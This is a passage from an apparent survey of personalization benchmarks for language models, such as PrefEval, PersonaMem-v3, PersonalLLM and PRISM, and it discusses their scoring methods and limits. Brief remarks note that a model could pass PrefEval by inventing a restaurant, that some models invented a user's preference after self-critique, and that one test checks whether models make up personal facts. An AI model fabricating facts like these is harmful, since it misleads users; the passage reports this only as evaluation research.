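The backslash means "in the first set but not the second". An item is too strict if an acceptable response can fail it, and the checklist is too loose if an unacceptable response can satisfy every item.

Nobody can list the members of A*, so the audit looks for counterexamples. For each checklist item, a language model tries to write a response that fails that item but satisfies all the others. If a judge, also a language model, finds the response acceptable, the audit deletes the item. The model then tries to write a response that satisfies the whole checklist but goes against the user's preference or a reference answer. If the judge rejects that response, the model proposes new items to exclude it.

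In practice, the evaluator accepts any response that satisfies at least half the items, so an unnecessary item can also let bad responses through. One user in the study dislikes physical sports and wants team-building ideas. A proposal for a "Team Sports Day" failed the two items about sports but satisfied the other two, so it passed. The audit deleted one of the items it had satisfied, a requirement to suggest creative collaborations, because a response could be fine without it. The proposal then satisfied only one item of three and failed.

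Li and colleagues tested the audit on 200 responses from PrefEval, a benchmark of stated preferences. A model had written half of them with the user's preference in view and half without it. Every response written without the preference passed the checklists from *PREF*, the method of scoring without reference texts, because ordinary good answers met the checklists' generic criteria. This is an extreme case of the completeness problem. The audit shortened those checklists from 5.11 items to 3.64 on average, but lowered false acceptances only from 100 to 89 percent. It added just 0.05 items per checklist, so it rarely supplied the missing preference.

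Li and colleagues' own audited checklists did much better, with 28 percent false acceptances and 15 percent false rejections. Some of that advantage probably comes from deriving the checklist items directly from the stated preference and the reference answer.

The audit's effect on how responses are ranked is less clear. The probability that *PREF* scored a good response above a bad one fell from 0.82 to 0.78 after the audit. Li and colleagues blame an inconsistent judge, which repeated only 77 percent of its decisions on identical items. When they kept its earlier decisions on the remaining items, this probability rose to 0.84. But for another evaluator, whose judge repeated 99.8 percent of its decisions, the probability fell from 0.53 to 0.45, which inconsistency can't easily explain.

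They report error rates and don't rank models before and after an audit. An audit could change a ranking, as the toddler question shows. Suppose answer A fully covers items 2, 4, 5 and 6, and answer B covers items 1, 5 and 6. A wins 0.57 to 0.43. Good advice needn't mention the closed daycare or the trips to the park, so an audit might delete items 2 and 4, and B would then win 0.60 to 0.40.

Li and colleagues tested their method on LaMP and PrefEval. It needs a reference answer, which LaMP-QA doesn't have, though the accepted forum answers might serve as one. The method uses the same small model, Qwen3-8B, to write the counterexamples, verify them and judge them, so one error can pass through all three steps.

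### Comparing one asker's checklist with another's

A checklist could pass the audit perfectly and still be the same for every asker. To find out whether its items are personal, researchers could score the same answer against the checklists of other people who asked nearly the same question. History should then raise the score on the asker's own checklist more than on the others:

personal gain = gain on own checklist − gain on similar askers' checklists

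Suppose an answer written without the parent's history scores 0.47 on the parent's own checklist, and one written with it scores 0.57. On the checklists of other parents with late-starting toddlers, the same two answers score 0.45 and 0.53. Only 0.02 of the 0.10 gain is then specific to this parent, and the rest comes from a more complete answer. The comparison has to use similar askers, because any answer about toddlers will do badly on a checklist about undergraduate research. No published study appears to have made this comparison with LaMP-QA.

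Some newer benchmarks account for differences between users in their scoring. *PrefDisco* (2025) defines its scoring levels around each user's preferred value, such as 2 out of 5 for the complexity of terminology, so the same answer can score well for one user and badly for another. *LUNAR* (2026) gives one score for covering the user's needs and another for using information about the user to go beyond generic advice.

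Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* that a checklist that looks personal can easily be general. They trained a model to write checklists from users' past texts. When they rewarded it only for items that the user's own text satisfied, every Amazon review by the users passed, but so did every review by a model that had seen no history. When they also rewarded items that imitations failed, 93 percent of the users' reviews passed, compared with 27 percent of the reviews written without history. The best fine-tuned imitations still passed 91 percent of the time. The training contrasted users with models, not with other users, so the items may partly describe how people in general write reviews.

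The accepted answers that Salemi and Zamani set aside can also help test whether a metric measures personal fit or general quality. *CoPA* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected Stack Exchange questions where the asker accepted one answer but the community gave more votes to another. A measure of personal fit should tend to score the accepted answer higher, while a measure of general quality should tend to favour the one with more votes. An AI judge that scored the answers directly gave both the same score in 75 to 85 percent of cases, depending on the subject. Su and colleagues then scored the answers against a profile of the asker, inferred from earlier posts, with six factors such as how much complexity the asker can handle. Ties fell to 18 to 26 percent, and the accepted answer scored higher in 51 to 55 percent of cases.

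When ties are left out, the accepted answer won 68 to 70 percent of the time with the profiles and 63 to 75 percent with the direct judge. Using the profiles produced far fewer ties but was not clearly more accurate in the cases it decided, though deciding the extra cases is still better than leaving them tied. Su and colleagues did not test any method with another asker's profile, so the six factors may describe what most askers want rather than what each asker wants.

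The disagreement between askers and voters may also have less to do with taste than it seems. Su and colleagues found that 73 percent of accepted answers appeared no earlier than the answer with the most votes, so most askers weren't just accepting the first reply. But a later answer has less time to collect votes, so some askers may have accepted an answer the community would have liked just as much if it had come first.

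## PrefEval and PersonaMem: tests of remembering stated preferences

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval, a benchmark designed to test whether models remember a user's stated preference and act on it unprompted. A user mentions a dislike, an allergy or a habit, and later asks a question where it matters. Because the designers wrote the preferences, nobody has to infer them from old ratings or titles. LaMP-QA's checklists, by contrast, record what an asker needed to know but seldom how that person likes to be helped.

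### One preference, three forms and two tasks

PrefEval pairs 1,000 preferences with questions on 20 everyday topics, such as travel, shopping and pets. Each preference comes in three forms, which makes 3,000 items. One user, for example, has a severe gluten intolerance and avoids restaurants that serve gluten. In the explicit form, the user says so in a single sentence. In the choice-based form, the user asks about lunch near the office, gets four suggestions and picks the salad bar with gluten-free dishes. In the persona-driven form, the user is a school librarian planning a reading event who mentions in passing that a bookstore café should have gluten-free snacks.

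Up to about 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation from real chatbot logs follow. Then the user mentions an upcoming visit to Rome and asks for must-try local restaurants. Zhao and colleagues chose questions like this because a good generic answer would probably go against the preference.

In the writing task, the model answers freely, and an AI judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, checks whether the response violates the preference, whether it mentions a preference, whether that preference is the right one, and whether the response is helpful. For a user with gluten intolerance, a response fails if it lists famous pasta restaurants without considering gluten or apologizes for not remembering what the user eats. A response that recommends two restaurants with gluten-free kitchens would pass. It may also include a riskier restaurant if it acknowledges the intolerance and explains how to avoid gluten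 there.

In the multiple-choice task, the model chooses from four options, only one of which fits the user's stated preference. If a user who avoids gluten asks where to eat in Rome, the options might be a pizzeria, a pasta bar, a bakery café and a gluten-free trattoria.

The judge seems to apply the rules reliably. When Zhao and colleagues checked 100 of its verdicts for each form of preference, people agreed with 92 to 97 percent of them. But this check doesn't validate the preferences themselves, which didn't come from real users. Claude 3 Sonnet generated about 10,000 preference–question pairs, and the researchers narrowed them down to 1,000 with help from other models.

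### Whether the two tasks agree

These are average scores from 2025 on the writing task, with the preference stated explicitly and ten exchanges between it and the question. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

| Model | Unprompted (%) | Reminded to use the preference (%) | Criticizes and revises its own answer (%) | Given the five most similar past exchanges (%) |
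|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 13.4 | 99.0 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 15.8 | 91.7 | 91.1 | 84.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.7 | 84.5 | 74.0 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.5 | 45.7 | 87.0 | 84.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.4 | 89.6 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 15.2 | 93.4 | 80.8 | 90.6 |

The paper's abstract reports unprompted accuracy below 10 percent for most models at this length, somewhat lower than these averages. The model with the highest score in the table, 99.0 percent, also served as the judge, so the scoring may be biased in its favour.

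At about the same length, the six models picked the right option 42 to 74 percent of the time without prompting, but wrote an acceptable answer only 10 to 17 percent of the time. Guessing would give 25 percent on the multiple-choice task. Recognizing a suitable answer is evidently much easier than producing one, partly because the options show the model what to look for.

Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between scores on the two tasks and suggest using the cheaper multiple-choice version as a substitute. But each data point is a combination of model, prompting method and conversation length. Long conversations lower both scores and retrieval raises both, so the scores could correlate well even if the tasks ranked the models differently. A developer choosing between two models needs to know whether the tasks rank them the same way when the method and length stay the same.

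Having a model criticize and revise its own answer raised Claude 3 Haiku's writing score from 15.8 to 91.1 percent. But on multiple choice, the same method generally did worse than no prompting for both Claude models and for Mixtral. When these models couldn't find the user's preference, they tended to invent one and switch to a random option.

### Answering without the history

The other problem with multiple choice is that a model may be able to guess the answer. Guo, Li and colleagues tested this in *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) with RealPref, a similar benchmark with 1,300 preferences and 100 invented users. One user avoids gym routines because she finds them monotonous. When she asks how to stay active, the options are community dance events, gym classes several nights a week, a daily home workout programme and a weightlifting schedule. Three of the four are structured routines,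 so the dance events stand out even to someone who knows nothing about her.

Guo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the questions without the conversation history. It answered 56.3 percent correctly, more than twice the 25 percent expected from guessing. They also made a true-or-false version, which presents one option and asks whether it would suit the user. Without the other options for comparison, the model scored 54.6 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

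They conclude that true-or-false questions are the better test. But when the model was given the conversation that revealed the preference, it scored 95 to 97 percent in both formats, about 40 percentage points more than without it. The multiple-choice format misleads mainly when people compare its scores with the 25 percent expected from random guessing instead of with the blind result. The blind test covered only one model, and a stronger one might guess better.

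PrefEval has no equivalent baseline for its multiple-choice task. For the writing task, Zhao and colleagues sampled answers from five models that hadn't seen the preference, then favoured the questions on which those answers most often violated it. A model without the history should therefore do badly on this task by design.

Models rank similarly on all three of RealPref's tasks, but the task in which they write their own answers separates them more clearly, with GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini leading by much more than on the other two. An AI judge scores each written answer from 1 to 5 for awareness of the preference, alignment with it and general quality. The judge's scores correlated at 0.88 with a person's scores on 100 answers.

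Newer models still struggle when the preference is less obvious. In one RealPref setting, users reveal a preference gradually, through their experiences over several conversations, and the whole history is about 37,000 tokens long. On a sample of true-or-false questions, GPT-5 mini answered 81.5 percent correctly and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, answered 67.9 percent correctly.

### Recall, instructions and preferences

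If a user asks for gluten-free restaurants in Rome, a model that suggests them is following an instruction. PrefEval gives the preference first and the request later, with other conversation in between, so its score can be seen as measuring recall plus instruction following.

The results largely support this view, although recall wasn't the main obstacle at ten exchanges. Adding one sentence that asked Claude 3 Sonnet to consider its earlier discussion with the user raised its score from 13.4 to 99.0 percent. The model could find and follow the preference but usually didn't unless told to, so the unprompted score depends heavily on whether the model uses preferences without a reminder. Stating several other preferences, even unrelated ones, also made models more likely to follow the first, perhaps because it showed that preferences mattered in the conversation.

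Recall becomes more important in longer conversations. After 300 exchanges, the reminder raised the score of OpenAI's o1-preview on restaurant questions from 14 to 98 percent. GPT-4o's score rose only from 5 to 23 percent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stayed at 2 percent. Models also followed a preference less often when it appeared in the middle of a 100-exchange conversation than near the beginning or end. The preference is the same wherever it appears, so this difference reflects the model's memory.

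Simple retrieval can remove much of the difficulty of remembering stated preferences. In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a basic method that splits past conversations into short passages and gives the model the 15 closest in meaning to the question. On the preference questions in LongMemEval, a test of memory across many conversations, GPT-4.1 mini scored 100 percent with these passages and only 16.7 percent with the full history. This suggests that the hard part was noticing the relevant passage. However, an AI judge marked the answers, and there were probably only about 30 preference questions, since the systems' scores mostly differ by multiples of about 3.3 points.

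The best reply is that serving a user requires respecting their stated preferences. Someone with a severe gluten intolerance will reject a list of pasta restaurants, however well written it is. The score also depends on the individual user by design. If another user asks the same question about Rome but avoids noisy places, the right answer changes. Few of LaMP's tasks show this dependence as clearly.

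This makes a failure more informative than a success. A model that recommends pasta to this user has almost certainly failed to serve them. A success shows only that the answer met a requirement, and as with LaMP-QA's checklists, two answers can both pass even if the user strongly prefers one. Failures are less serious when the preference is milder. Another PrefEval user prefers vinyl to streaming, but might still be glad to hear about a great album available only online.

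Training a model on PrefEval raises its score, even on topics left out of training. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 80 percent of the topics, using only explicit preferences. The model's score on restaurant questions with persona-driven preferences rose from 1.8 to 55.4 percent. Zhao and colleagues didn't check whether users also liked the trained model's answers better.

In LikeBench, DeepSeek R1 was more likable than Qwen3 even though its memory was less accurate. Rahman and Sun measured memory by asking each model to list what it knew about the user and calculating the share of correct facts. Qwen3 also listed more facts, 43 per user compared with R1's 17, so it didn't get its higher accuracy by listing very little.

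Qwen3's lower likability seems to have more to do with style than with memory. A simulated user rated each response from 1 to 5 on up to seven qualities. The two models differed most in response length (3.65 for R1 and 2.31 for Qwen3) and formality (3.34 and 2.45). The gap was smaller for bringing up personal details naturally (3.79 and 3.19), the quality closest to memory. Qwen3 scored lower on all seven, so lower overall quality may explain part of the difference.

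This comparison also involves only two of the five models tested. GPT-5 did well on both memory and likability, so the results don't show that memory and likability are unrelated. Rahman and Sun also had models keep a running summary of the user's preferences, which raised GPT-5's likability by 3 percent and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2 percent but didn't help the other three. To check the simulated user, the researchers reviewed the outputs for five of the 50 profiles and found "strong alignment" with its scores, but gave no figure.

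### PersonaMem and its three versions

PersonaMem extends the test from a single preference to a long history in which preferences change. In the first version, from 2025, a model reads a simulated user's past conversations and picks the most suitable of four prepared responses. This version also has a generation task, but Guo and colleagues point out that it only checks which of the four responses the model gives the highest probability. Both tasks therefore test whether the model can recognize a suitable response, without requiring it to write one.

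The second version, from late 2025, uses everyday chatbot tasks such as improving emails, translating and asking medical questions, in which people reveal preferences without stating them. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) keeps this type of conversation but tests models on a much wider range of tasks. Models now write their own answers, rank social media posts, reply to messages and decide whether to contact the user.

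The third version also starts from real behaviour. It has 200 users with more than a million recorded interactions on Meta's platforms, such as likes, saves and skipped posts. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset draws each synthetic user's history from the pooled activity of about ten people with similar interests. GPT-5.5 then inferred preferences from repeated behaviour and wrote matching profiles, posts and conversations. A user in PersonaMem-v3 may therefore combine tastes that no single person has.

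One of the new tasks predicts behaviour. The model ranks 16 posts, including one that the user responded to positively shortly afterwards and several that the user skipped or disliked. The measure, NDCG@5, gives credit only if the right post is among the first five:

score = 1 / log₂(rank + 1)

A system scores 1 for ranking the correct post first, 0.63 for ranking it second and 0.39 for ranking it fifth. If only one post counts as correct, a random order would average about 0.18. The best of the eight systems that Jiang and colleagues tested scored 0.353, so the models learn a little about what will interest the user. This test is closer to measuring real choices than a test of stated preferences is, although people also respond to posts they wouldn't ask for.

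The best system overall, Claude Opus 4.8 searching the history with coding tools, scored 53.7 percent. Retrieval was less successful here than on LongMemEval, and its effect depended on the task. Across all tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 53.4 percent with the full history and 48.8 percent with Mem0, a commercial memory tool that retrieves stored facts. On personalized chatbot answers alone, it scored higher with Mem0, at 53.7 percent compared with 46.6 percent with the full history.

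### When using a preference is a mistake

PrefEval can't detect when a model brings up personal information that isn't relevant, because the user's preference matters in every question it includes. A model that mentions gluten in every conversation would therefore lose no points. But a person who once asked about facial surgery probably doesn't want a hotel recommendation to mention it, and a question about how language models work doesn't call for a remark about the user's favourite food.

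Including cases where a preference is irrelevant can reverse a benchmark's ranking. Suppose model A uses a preference in 95 percent of relevant cases and 60 percent of irrelevant ones, while model B uses it in 85 percent and 5 percent. A test with only relevant cases puts A ahead by 10 points. If half the cases are irrelevant and leaving the preference out of those counts as correct, B scores 90 percent and A scores 67.5 percent. But a model that never personalizes would score 50 percent on this test, so a benchmark should report the two rates of use separately.

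PersonaMem-v3 has separate tasks for this. Some ask general questions that don't need personal information, and others test whether the model keeps quiet about a sensitive event, such as a divorce or an illness. A third kind checks whether it respects a request not to use something. There are also tests for repetition, since even a relevant interest becomes tiresome if every answer comes back to it. Here are some of the scores for two models, each with the full history and with a short written summary of it:

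| Task | GPT-5.5, full history (%) | GPT-5.5, summary (%) | Gemini 3.5 Flash, full history (%) | Gemini 3.5 Flash, summary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized chatbot answers | 46.6 | 57.7 | 45.3 | 52.5 |
| Restraint on general questions | 85.2 | 77.9 | 75.1 | 78.0 |
| Restraint about sensitive events | 64.2 | 63.1 | 38.0 | 60.2 |
| Restraint where personalization is unwelcome | 78.5 | 73.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 |

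With a summary, GPT-5.5 gave better personalized answers but showed less restraint, especially on general questions. Jiang and colleagues call this kind of trade-off an "over-personalization tax". It isn't inevitable, since the summary improved all four of Gemini's scores. But a developer who measured only the personalized answers would see both models improve and miss GPT-5.5's reduced restraint.

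Some of RealPref's questions reward models for inferring preferences that the user never mentioned but that supposedly follow from others. For instance, a woman who likes street food, quirky hotels and unconventional make-up is supposed to dislike blockbuster films. Models did worse on these questions than on those about preferences the user had stated, which Guo and colleagues interpret as a lack of initiative. But a person with those three tastes might love blockbusters, so a model that doesn't guess may be serving her better.

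The benchmarks differ on whether a response should mention the preference it uses. Suppose a model recommends dance events to the woman who dislikes gym routines and says it remembers that she finds such routines monotonous. RealPref requires a mention like this for full marks on awareness. PersonaMem-v3 fails responses that make their personalization too explicit, for example by telling users "I know you like X". PrefEval accepts the recommendation with or without the explanation. The designers chose all three rules themselves rather than basing them on users' comparisons of the two versions.

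Following a preference could also make an answer less accurate. PrefEval's judge is given the preference, the question and the response, but doesn't check facts such as whether a recommended restaurant serves gluten-free food, so a model could pass by inventing a restaurant. RealPref's quality score similarly rewards specific and useful advice without verifying it. A direct test would be to give a model questions with known answers twice, with and without a stated preference in the conversation, and count how many answers are correct without the preference but wrong with it.

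In a narrower check, PersonaMem-v3 gives the model a small task that requires a personal fact the user has never shared, to see whether the model makes one up. GPT-5.5 passed 89 percent of the time with the full history but only 66 percent when it searched the history as a coding agent. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 47 percent of the time with the full history and 72 percent with the summary.

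## PersonalLLM and other stand-ins for users

PrefEval and RealPref describe their invented users in words, so a designer or an AI judge has to decide which response each user would like. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) instead defines each simulated user by a formula that gives every response an exact score. The formula combines several reward models' predictions of how much people will like a response.

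### Users made from reward models

PersonalLLM has 10,402 open-ended prompts, 1,000 of them reserved for testing. Eight leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, answered every prompt, and ten reward models scored every answer. Simulated user i gives response y to prompt x the score

Rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ,₁ × RM₁(x, y) + wᵢ,₂ × RM₂(x, y) + … + wᵢ,₁₀ × RM₁₀(x, y)

where RM₁ is the score from the first reward model and wᵢ,₁ is the weight that user i puts on it. No weight is negative, and each user's weights add up to 1.

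Take the question about the leaking tap, with two responses and only two reward models. The scores are invented:

| | Five-step list | Essay on plumbing |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Reward model 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Ana (weights 0.8 and 0.2) | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Her neighbour (weights 0.2 and 0.8) | 4.8 | 5.8 |

Ana prefers the list and her neighbour prefers the essay. Anyone who gives the first reward model a weight above 0.4 will also prefer the list.

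Zollo and colleagues draw the weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, with a setting α that controls how evenly a user's weights are spread. If α is large, everyone has similar weights and likes the same responses. If it is very small, each user follows a single reward model. The sum of a user's squared weights shows where a population lies between these extremes. It is 1 for a user who follows one reward model and 0.1 for a user who weights all ten equally, and its expected value is

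(α + 1) / (10α + 1)

In the main experiments α is 0.05, which gives 0.70, so most simulated users stay fairly close to one reward model.

### Whether simulated users disagree as people do

In simulated populations of 1,000 users, a majority shared the same favourite response on only about half of the prompts. When Zollo and colleagues instead used one reward model to score the responses for 500 written personas, a majority agreed on close to 90 percent of prompts. At least five of the eight responses were somebody's favourite on about 60 percent of prompts with the simulated users and 30 percent with the personas. The comparison is a little unfair to the personas, since using ten reward models allows more variety in the simulated users' preferences, and 1,000 users are more likely than 500 to include someone with an unusual favourite.

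The simulated users also disagreed more about responses to prompts containing words like "imagine" or "poem" than about responses to questions beginning with "who" or "when", as people presumably would. But more disagreement isn't necessarily more realistic. Zollo and colleagues didn't have people rank the eight responses, so we can't compare the simulated users' level of disagreement with that of real people.

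PersonalLLM directly compares its simulated users with people only once, using OpinionQA, a set of survey questions that large samples of Americans have answered. The score is 1 minus the distance between two distributions of answers. The simulated population scored 0.839 against the US population, higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study. But this measure compares whole populations. If the same share of Americans and simulated users choose each answer, the match is perfect even if no simulated user resembles any particular American. A high score also doesn't seem to require much understanding of people. Ada, a small early OpenAI model, scored 0.78 to 0.84 across demographic groups, while the more capable text-davinci-003 scored around 0.70.

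### Exact scores and what they assume

The formula's main advantage is that researchers know each user's true preferences and can check exactly how well a method recovers them. They can also create as many users as they like. Zollo and colleagues built a database of 10,000, each with 50 past choices, to test whether a model can learn about a new user from similar ones. The formula can also score any new response, so a model doesn't have to match a reference text. A simulated user always gives the same answer to the same question, which removes the problem of unreliable labels. *PAFO* (2026), a paper on fairness in personalized reward models, calls PersonalLLM a "controllable benchmark" for these simulations.

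A model can still score higher without knowing the user. In one experiment, Llama 3 8B answered a prompt from each of 1,000 users after seeing up to five responses the user had liked best on similar prompts. It scored higher than it did without any history, but it also did so after seeing the responses the user liked least, even when these were falsely labelled as liked. Zollo and colleagues explain that all the examples came from models stronger than Llama, so imitating any of them improves the answer. Real favourites helped most, so part of the gain probably reflects the user's preferences. Testing the model with a random user's favourites would show how large that part is.

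The weights also matter. *LoRe* (2025), which proposes a method for learning personalized reward models, reports that every method it tested on PersonalLLM did better as the users became more alike, so scores are highest where personalization matters least. At the other extreme, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) sets α as low as 0.001. Nearly all of a user's weight then typically falls on one of the ten reward models (the expected sum of squared weights is 0.99), and learning the user's preferences amounts to identifying that model. Zollo and colleagues had already found that users clustered tightly around the reward models at α = 0.01.

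The largest assumption is that people's preferences vary only within the range covered by the reward models. The weights can't be negative, so if all ten reward models score response A above response B, every possible simulated user prefers A. For example, if they all score a courteous, complete answer above a blunt one-liner, no choice of weights can simulate the many people who want the one-liner.

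One reason to expect such gaps is that developers usually train reward models on the pooled judgments of many people, which averages out the individual differences that personalization is about. The remaining disagreements between reward models may come from their training data, their size or errors. Six of PersonalLLM's ten reward models come from two developers. PersonalLLM also draws the weights in the same way for all ten, which makes the preferences each one encodes equally common among its simulated users. There is no evidence that real preferences are distributed like that.

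Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their users are faithful copies of people, and they list the personas' realism as one of the benchmark's limits. They also reject the usual alternative of describing a person in words and having somebody judge on that person's behalf, which they consider reductive and too uniform.

### Choosing for a written persona

*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) returns to human judgment for its labels. It has 8,298 cases, each with a persona, a question and two responses, and the model must pick the response that suits the persona better. The researchers expanded 20 real profiles into 1,700 personas and selected 200 by hand. Nine annotators then played the part of each user and chose the better response. For the medium and hard cases, the researchers dropped pairs on which the annotators agreed too little.

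The label therefore records what outsiders agree a certain type of person would like. Annotators were told to look for attention to several parts of the profile, which may reward personalization that is merely conspicuous. One winning answer about staying healthy mentions the user's 5:30 a.m. training, Apple Watch, cold brew coffee and taste for Spanish tapas. A real user might find this helpful or slightly unnerving, and the answer might well fail on PersonaMem-v3, which penalizes overly explicit personalization.

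Models did better with the persona than without it, so the score depends on information about the user. It also depends a lot on general quality. On questions written for a particular persona, choosing the response that a reward model rated as more helpful matched the annotators' choice 70 percent of the time, while the best model with access to the persona averaged 77.7 percent. In the easy cases, the response rated as more verbose was right 84 percent of the time. Tao and colleagues conclude that their labels have little to do with such qualities, because the correlations across all responses are weak. But those correlations mix answers to different questions, which can hide a consistent difference within each pair.

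Tehenan, Chamoun and Vlachos (2025), in *MTPA*, avoid invented profiles by using respondents to three large social surveys, including the World Values Survey. They describe each person by up to 33 traits, such as age, religion and trust in science, and add the description to the model's prompt. They then measure

persona effect = score with the persona − score without it

The survey respondents are real people, but they never chose between the model's answers, so the scores don't measure their preferences. The scores come from existing tests of truthfulness, cultural norms and social bias. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, adding personas raised GPT-5's score from 0.800 to 0.865 and lowered GPT-4o's from 0.900 to 0.788. Such a test can show that information about a user makes answers less accurate, which PrefEval's judge would miss. The size of the effect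 is uncertain because all four models' baseline scores are exact multiples of 0.1, which suggests that the test used very few questions.

### Language models that judge as a particular person

Many researchers have replaced the annotators with a language model, which they give a description of the user and ask which response that user would prefer. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) ran an early check of this practice against real people's own answers. GPT-4 agreed with those people 72.5 percent of the time on average across four datasets, where guessing would give 50 percent. Agreement was 94.6 percent on one dataset, in which one of the two options openly reflects the persona, and averaged 65 percent on the other three.

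Some of that agreement has nothing to do with the person. On responses from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, GPT-4 was right 72.7 percent of the time whether it had the full profile or only the user's religion. Dong and colleagues point out that one response is often so much better that the persona hardly matters. But on the OpinionQA survey questions, which have no better answer, the full profile raised accuracy from 58.8 to 63.4 percent.

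They blame the low figures on what they call persona sparsity. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, doesn't help much in predicting what they like to drink. Crowd workers also had difficulty predicting other people's survey answers from their profiles. Their majority vote was right 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 62.3 percent for GPT-4 on the same questions. This also casts doubt on labels from annotators who play a persona, as in PersonaFeedback. When asked how certain it was, GPT-4 reported high certainty on only 16 percent of the OpinionQA questions, but it was about 80 percent accurate on those.

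Later studies gave the judge better information. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the persona with up to eight of the person's own past judgments. Thirty-two annotators had compared pairs of responses for helpfulness or harmlessness, with "neutral" as a third option. On helpfulness, the judge was 51.5 percent accurate when given the right annotator's judgments and 47.1 percent accurate when given other annotators' judgments. On harmlessness, the figures were 47.7 and 45.0 percent. This wrong-user control showed a small personal effect. But the method didn't reliably beat a rule that always predicts the annotator's most frequent answer, just as the user's average rating was hard to beat in predicting book ratings. The best version used the annotators' spoken explanations of their choices and reached 55.8 percent on helpfulness and 58.1 percent on harmlessness.

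*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated users can at least rank models correctly. Real people talked with four models and ranked them, and GPT-4o did the same while playing each person, based on their demographics and self-described values and wishes. Averaged over everyone, the simulated and human preferences correlated at 0.98 to 0.99, although a high correlation is easier to get with only four models.

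The simulation was much worse for individuals. GPT-4o identified a person's favourite model 40.1 percent of the time when it read that person's actual conversations and 32.3 percent when it held its own conversations, with 25 percent expected by chance. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8 percent of the time. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first-listed model highest in 44.9 percent of trials and the last-listed model highest in 7.2 percent, although the order was random.

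The simulation given the real conversations also reversed the order of the top two models. This comparison mattered most for personalization, because one model had learned from each user's individual preferences and the other from everyone's preferences combined. People had only slightly favoured the individual version, and the reversal may be chance. But personalized and general models will often be this close, and a simulation that gets the broad ranking right can still be no help in choosing between them.

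GPT-4o was no longer a leading model by 2026, and Kirk and colleagues used a simple simulation method. A newer model with more of the user's history might do better, but neither change would help if the profile lacks the information that determines the choice.

### How often researchers check their personas

*Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 studies that used synthetic personas, all from leading AI conferences between 2023 and 2025. Only 35 percent discussed in their main text whether the personas were representative. Forty-three percent aimed to represent people in general, without specifying a population, and 60 percent used interactions that real users would be unlikely to have with a model.

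Batzner and colleagues propose a six-part checklist covering the application, the population, the source of the data, realism, reproducibility and how far the results generalize. Its questions include whether the personas match the distribution of the relevant users and whether the experiment resembles real use. PersonalLLM does well on reproducibility because its data and code are public, but it has no defined population for its weights to match.

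The review covers only papers with "persona" in the title or abstract and leaves out preprints and workshop papers. A study can discuss representativeness and still use unrepresentative personas, so the 35 percent is a better measure of reporting than of quality.

### From a formula to a person

A high score on PersonalLLM shows that a method can recover a specified preference function from examples of its choices. Zollo and colleagues compare PersonalLLM with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Progress on ImageNet carried over to practical uses even though its task, which includes telling 120 dog breeds apart, was unrealistic. The analogy supports using simulated users to develop methods. It gives less reason to trust the results, because ImageNet's photographs show real objects, while PersonalLLM's preferences come from other models.

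There is some evidence that mixtures can describe people. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) also treats each user as a weighted combination of basic reward functions, but it learns those functions from data. After tests on synthetic users, the method adapted GPT-4o to real people, who preferred the adapted answers to the default ones 67 percent of the time. It would be useful to add a wrong-user control, with answers based on another person's weights.

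Researchers could test PersonalLLM's mixtures in a similar way by asking people to rank the eight responses to a few dozen prompts, then fitting each person's weights to half of their rankings. Those weights should predict that person's other rankings better than either a single set of weights fitted to everybody or another person's weights. Repeating some prompts would also show how reliable the rankings are.

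Developers mostly use the benchmark to choose between methods, so it also matters whether methods rank in the same order with real users. *LoRe* allows a rough comparison because it includes two datasets of human judgments. Two rival methods, VPL and PAL, did poorly on PersonalLLM and on PRISM, a human dataset with more than a thousand users in this test, but did well on human comparisons of Reddit summaries from only 40 people. *LoRe* attributes the difference to the number of users. If that is right, the number of users affected the ranking more than whether they were real.

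## PRISM and Chatbot Arena: choices made by real people

PRISM, one of the human datasets in the *LoRe* comparison, records how much people liked different answers to prompts they had written themselves. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models, collects similar judgments as votes. Both fit the definition of preference alignment much better than old film tags or invented users do.

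For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowd workers born in 75 countries, though the sample leans White, Western and educated. Participants first answered a survey about their background, their values and how an AI model should behave. Most then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about a subject people around them disagree on.

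Up to four models, drawn at random from 21, answered the first prompt in each conversation. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a hidden score from 1 to 100. The model with the highest score continued the conversation alone and gave two versions of each later answer. PRISM contains 68,371 ratings from 8,011 conversations, or about 46 ratings per person. The later ratings are less informative because the two answers come from the same model and tend to be similar. The models were also told to stay within about 50 words, so PRISM has little data on who likes long answers.

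Participants' survey answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a model. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topics, the models or the task design may have weakened the link.

### One answer, several ratings

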